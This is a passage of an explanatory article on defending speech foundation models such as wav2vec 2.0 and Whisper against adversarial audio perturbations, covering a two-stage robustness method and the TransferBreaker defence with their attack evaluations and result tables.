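With β = 30, two layers with movements of 0.1 and 0.5 give D = 0.48, close to the larger value, whereas their average is 0.3. The model learns to lower D while a second term keeps its output for clean speech close to that of the original model:

minimise over θ: 𝔼[max over δ of D + 0.2 · change in clean features]

This stage needs no labels because it measures only movement. Mousavi and colleagues used 100 hours of speech from Common Voice, with ten PGD steps and a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. Zhang and colleagues used a related idea to harden their speech tokenizer.

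Both parts of the loss matter. On wav2vec 2.0, stabilising all the layers raised average accuracy under attack by 43.8 percentage points, while stabilising only the last layer raised it by 22.6. Without the term for clean features, feature movement fell by 93% instead of 82%, but accuracy under attack rose by only 13.5 points and accuracy on clean speech fell by 20.8. A model can reduce movement by making the features of all recordings more alike, which also brings them closer to the boundaries.

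### Widening the margins

Once a task is known, its developer freezes the model and trains the layer mixture and classifier on clean, labelled speech. The second stage then changes only the classifier, with a loss that rewards distance to the boundaries:

classification loss − 2 · m_τ(x)

Here m_τ is a smooth version of the distance to the nearest boundary. In the two-label example, changing the −2 in f to −1.5 would widen the angry clip's margin from 0.2 to 0.3, but it would also bring the boundary 0.1 closer to every sad clip. The loss averages over all training clips, so it favours boundaries that leave room on both sides.

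Accuracy under attack was 2.5 percentage points higher with the smooth version than with the exact minimum. This may be because the exact minimum depends only on the nearest boundary, even when several others are almost as close.

This stage uses no adversarial examples. Across the three models and four tasks, it raised accuracy under attack by an average of 4.0 points and lowered accuracy on clean speech by 1.1 points. Most of the gain came from the first stage, which had raised accuracy under attack by 46.4 points and lowered accuracy on clean speech by 2.1.

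### Four attacks at 30 dB

Mousavi and colleagues limited each perturbation to 30 dB below the speech. They ran four untargeted white-box attacks with 50 steps each and two starting points:

- an automatic form of PGD that raises the classification loss
- an adaptive attack that shrinks the margin
- an adaptive attack that moves the representation as far as possible
- an attack that uses auditory masking to shape the perturbation

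A clip counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under each of the four attacks. This is stricter than reporting the most damaging attack, because different attacks can fool the model on different clips. On emotion classification, the fully defended wav2vec 2.0 scored between 32.1% and 45.8% against the individual attacks, but 29.6% against all four. The masking attack did the least damage, so testing with only that attack would have made the defence look much stronger.

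The table shows the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 on clean speech and under attack:

| Task | No defence | Two-stage defence | Full adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 95.2% → 5.5% | 92.3% → 67.4% | 91.0% → 82.9% |
| Intention behind a command | 94.1% → 2.7% | 91.6% → 66.7% | 90.8% → 77.5% |
| Speaker identity | 87.6% → 0.5% | 83.6% → 37.7% | 82.1% → 53.0% |
| Emotion (four labels) | 67.5% → 0.8% | 64.0% → 29.6% | 62.6% → 38.7% |

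Without a defence, none of the three foundation models exceeded 7.5% accuracy on any task under attack. With the two-stage defence, HuBERT and WavLM did slightly better than wav2vec 2.0, reaching 33% and 34% on emotion and 42% and 44% on speaker identity.

Full adversarial training gives more protection but takes 10.7 GPU-hours per task. The two-stage method takes 18.9 GPU-hours once for each foundation model and 0.37 for each task, so it uses less compute in total when there are two or more tasks. For all four tasks, it takes about 20 GPU-hours instead of 43.

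Mousavi and colleagues trained the classifiers three times but ran the first stage only once, so the published margins of error leave out variation between runs of that stage. The comparison covers only attacks that changed files directly, and none aimed for a particular wrong label. The movement condition doesn't make the results a guarantee, because finding a large movement with an attack doesn't prove that no larger one exists.

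### Why emotion and identity stay weakest

For emotion, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right 25% of the time if the four emotions were equally common, and no perturbation could change its answer. The defended wav2vec 2.0 scored only about five points higher. The 37.7% for speaker identity is a much larger gain over guessing, which would almost never be right because the dataset has more than 1,200 speakers.

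Low accuracy on clean speech explains only part of the difference between tasks. The defended model kept about 73% of its clean accuracy on keywords and intentions, but about 46% on emotion and 45% on speaker identity.

The likely reason is small margins, although Mousavi and colleagues don't publish margins for each task. With more than 1,200 speakers, each voice has many boundaries around it, and the nearest is probably close. Emotion has only four labels, but they overlap, and a good classifier should place an ambiguous clip near a boundary. Pushing the boundary away would make the classifier overconfident about the clip, so more robustness might not be desirable for such clips.

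Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found the opposite order in an earlier paper, *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*. They assumed that the attacker knows the foundation model but not the task. Their attack pushes the average of all the layers away from its original value. On clips that wav2vec 2.0 had classified correctly, accuracy fell to 56% for intentions and 66% for keywords, but only to 79% for emotion and 81% for speaker identity.

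Part of the difference may come from the choice of clips, since starting with correctly classified ones removes many of the ambiguous emotions, which are the easiest to change. The attacker also couldn't aim at a boundary without knowing the classifier. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack that Mousavi and colleagues designed to maximise movement also did more damage to emotion and identity than to the other two tasks.

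### TransferBreaker

These defences protect classifiers against attackers who have the model's parameters. TransferBreaker, which Nafez and colleagues also published in October 2026, protects private, fine-tuned speech recognisers against attacks computed on the public model they came from. (Three of the researchers worked on both projects.)

Standard adversarial training computes perturbations on the model being trained. For small perturbations, Nafez and colleagues show that this roughly amounts to minimising:

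ℓ(x) + ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖

The second term makes the model less sensitive in every direction, which the paper argues is too much to demand of a recogniser. Only the directions that damage the public model matter here, so TransferBreaker computes many of its training perturbations on a frozen copy of that model.

It also penalises the distance between two sets of features, those of the private model for the attacked recording and those of the public model for the clean one. The full loss is:

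ℓ(x) + 4 · ℓ(x + δ) + 2.5 · average squared distance between the features

An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can use it to train an imitation of the private model, then attack the imitation. To prepare for this, TransferBreaker computes about half of its perturbations on both models together. Over ten steps, the private model's share of the combined gradient rises from 5% to 50%, so the perturbation starts out suited to the public model and gradually adapts to the private one.

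The table gives average word error rates:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean speech | Attack computed on the public model | Attack computed on an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% | not reported |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% | 45.0% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 43.1% |

The last column covers fewer languages and models than the others. Against an attacker who uses only the public model, TransferBreaker is clearly better than standard adversarial training, and it loses less accuracy on clean speech. Training standard adversarial models for longer didn't close the gap. For Whisper in Polish, doubling the training lowered the error rate under attack only from 44.0% to 41.5%, compared with 24.2% for TransferBreaker.

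Training with TransferBreaker takes about 1.8 times as long as training with the standard method. Training Whisper this way took nearly 21 hours on a gaming graphics card, while ordinary fine-tuning would have taken less than two.

### Attackers who imitate the private model

Most of TransferBreaker's advantage disappears when the attacker trains an imitation. The 1.9-percentage-point difference from standard adversarial training is small, and Nafez and colleagues didn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

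They also measured how the damage grows with the attacker's knowledge. These are averages for TransferBreaker versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese:

| What the attacker has | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17.0% |
| The public model | 25.9% |
| The public model, the defence method and other speech data | 44.6% |
| The same, but with the company's own training data | 49.1% |
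| The private model's parameters | 57.8% |

Keeping a model's training data secret adds little protection. An attacker who trained an imitation of the model on public audiobooks did almost as much damage as one who had the original training recordings. Keeping the parameters secret helps somewhat, since attacks built with an imitation were weaker than attacks built with the real model, even when both had been trained on the same data.

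For Whisper in Polish, the training that deals with imitations slightly weakened resistance to the public-model attack. Under that attack, full TransferBreaker had an error rate of 24.2%, compared with 22.4% for a version trained only on perturbations from the public model. Under the imitation attack, full TransferBreaker's error rate was 44.1%, compared with 57.6% for the other version. A company therefore has to decide which attacker is more likely.

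Nafez and colleagues didn't test TransferBreaker against targeted attacks. It might do better against those, but at a word error rate of 43%, a short command might still get through.
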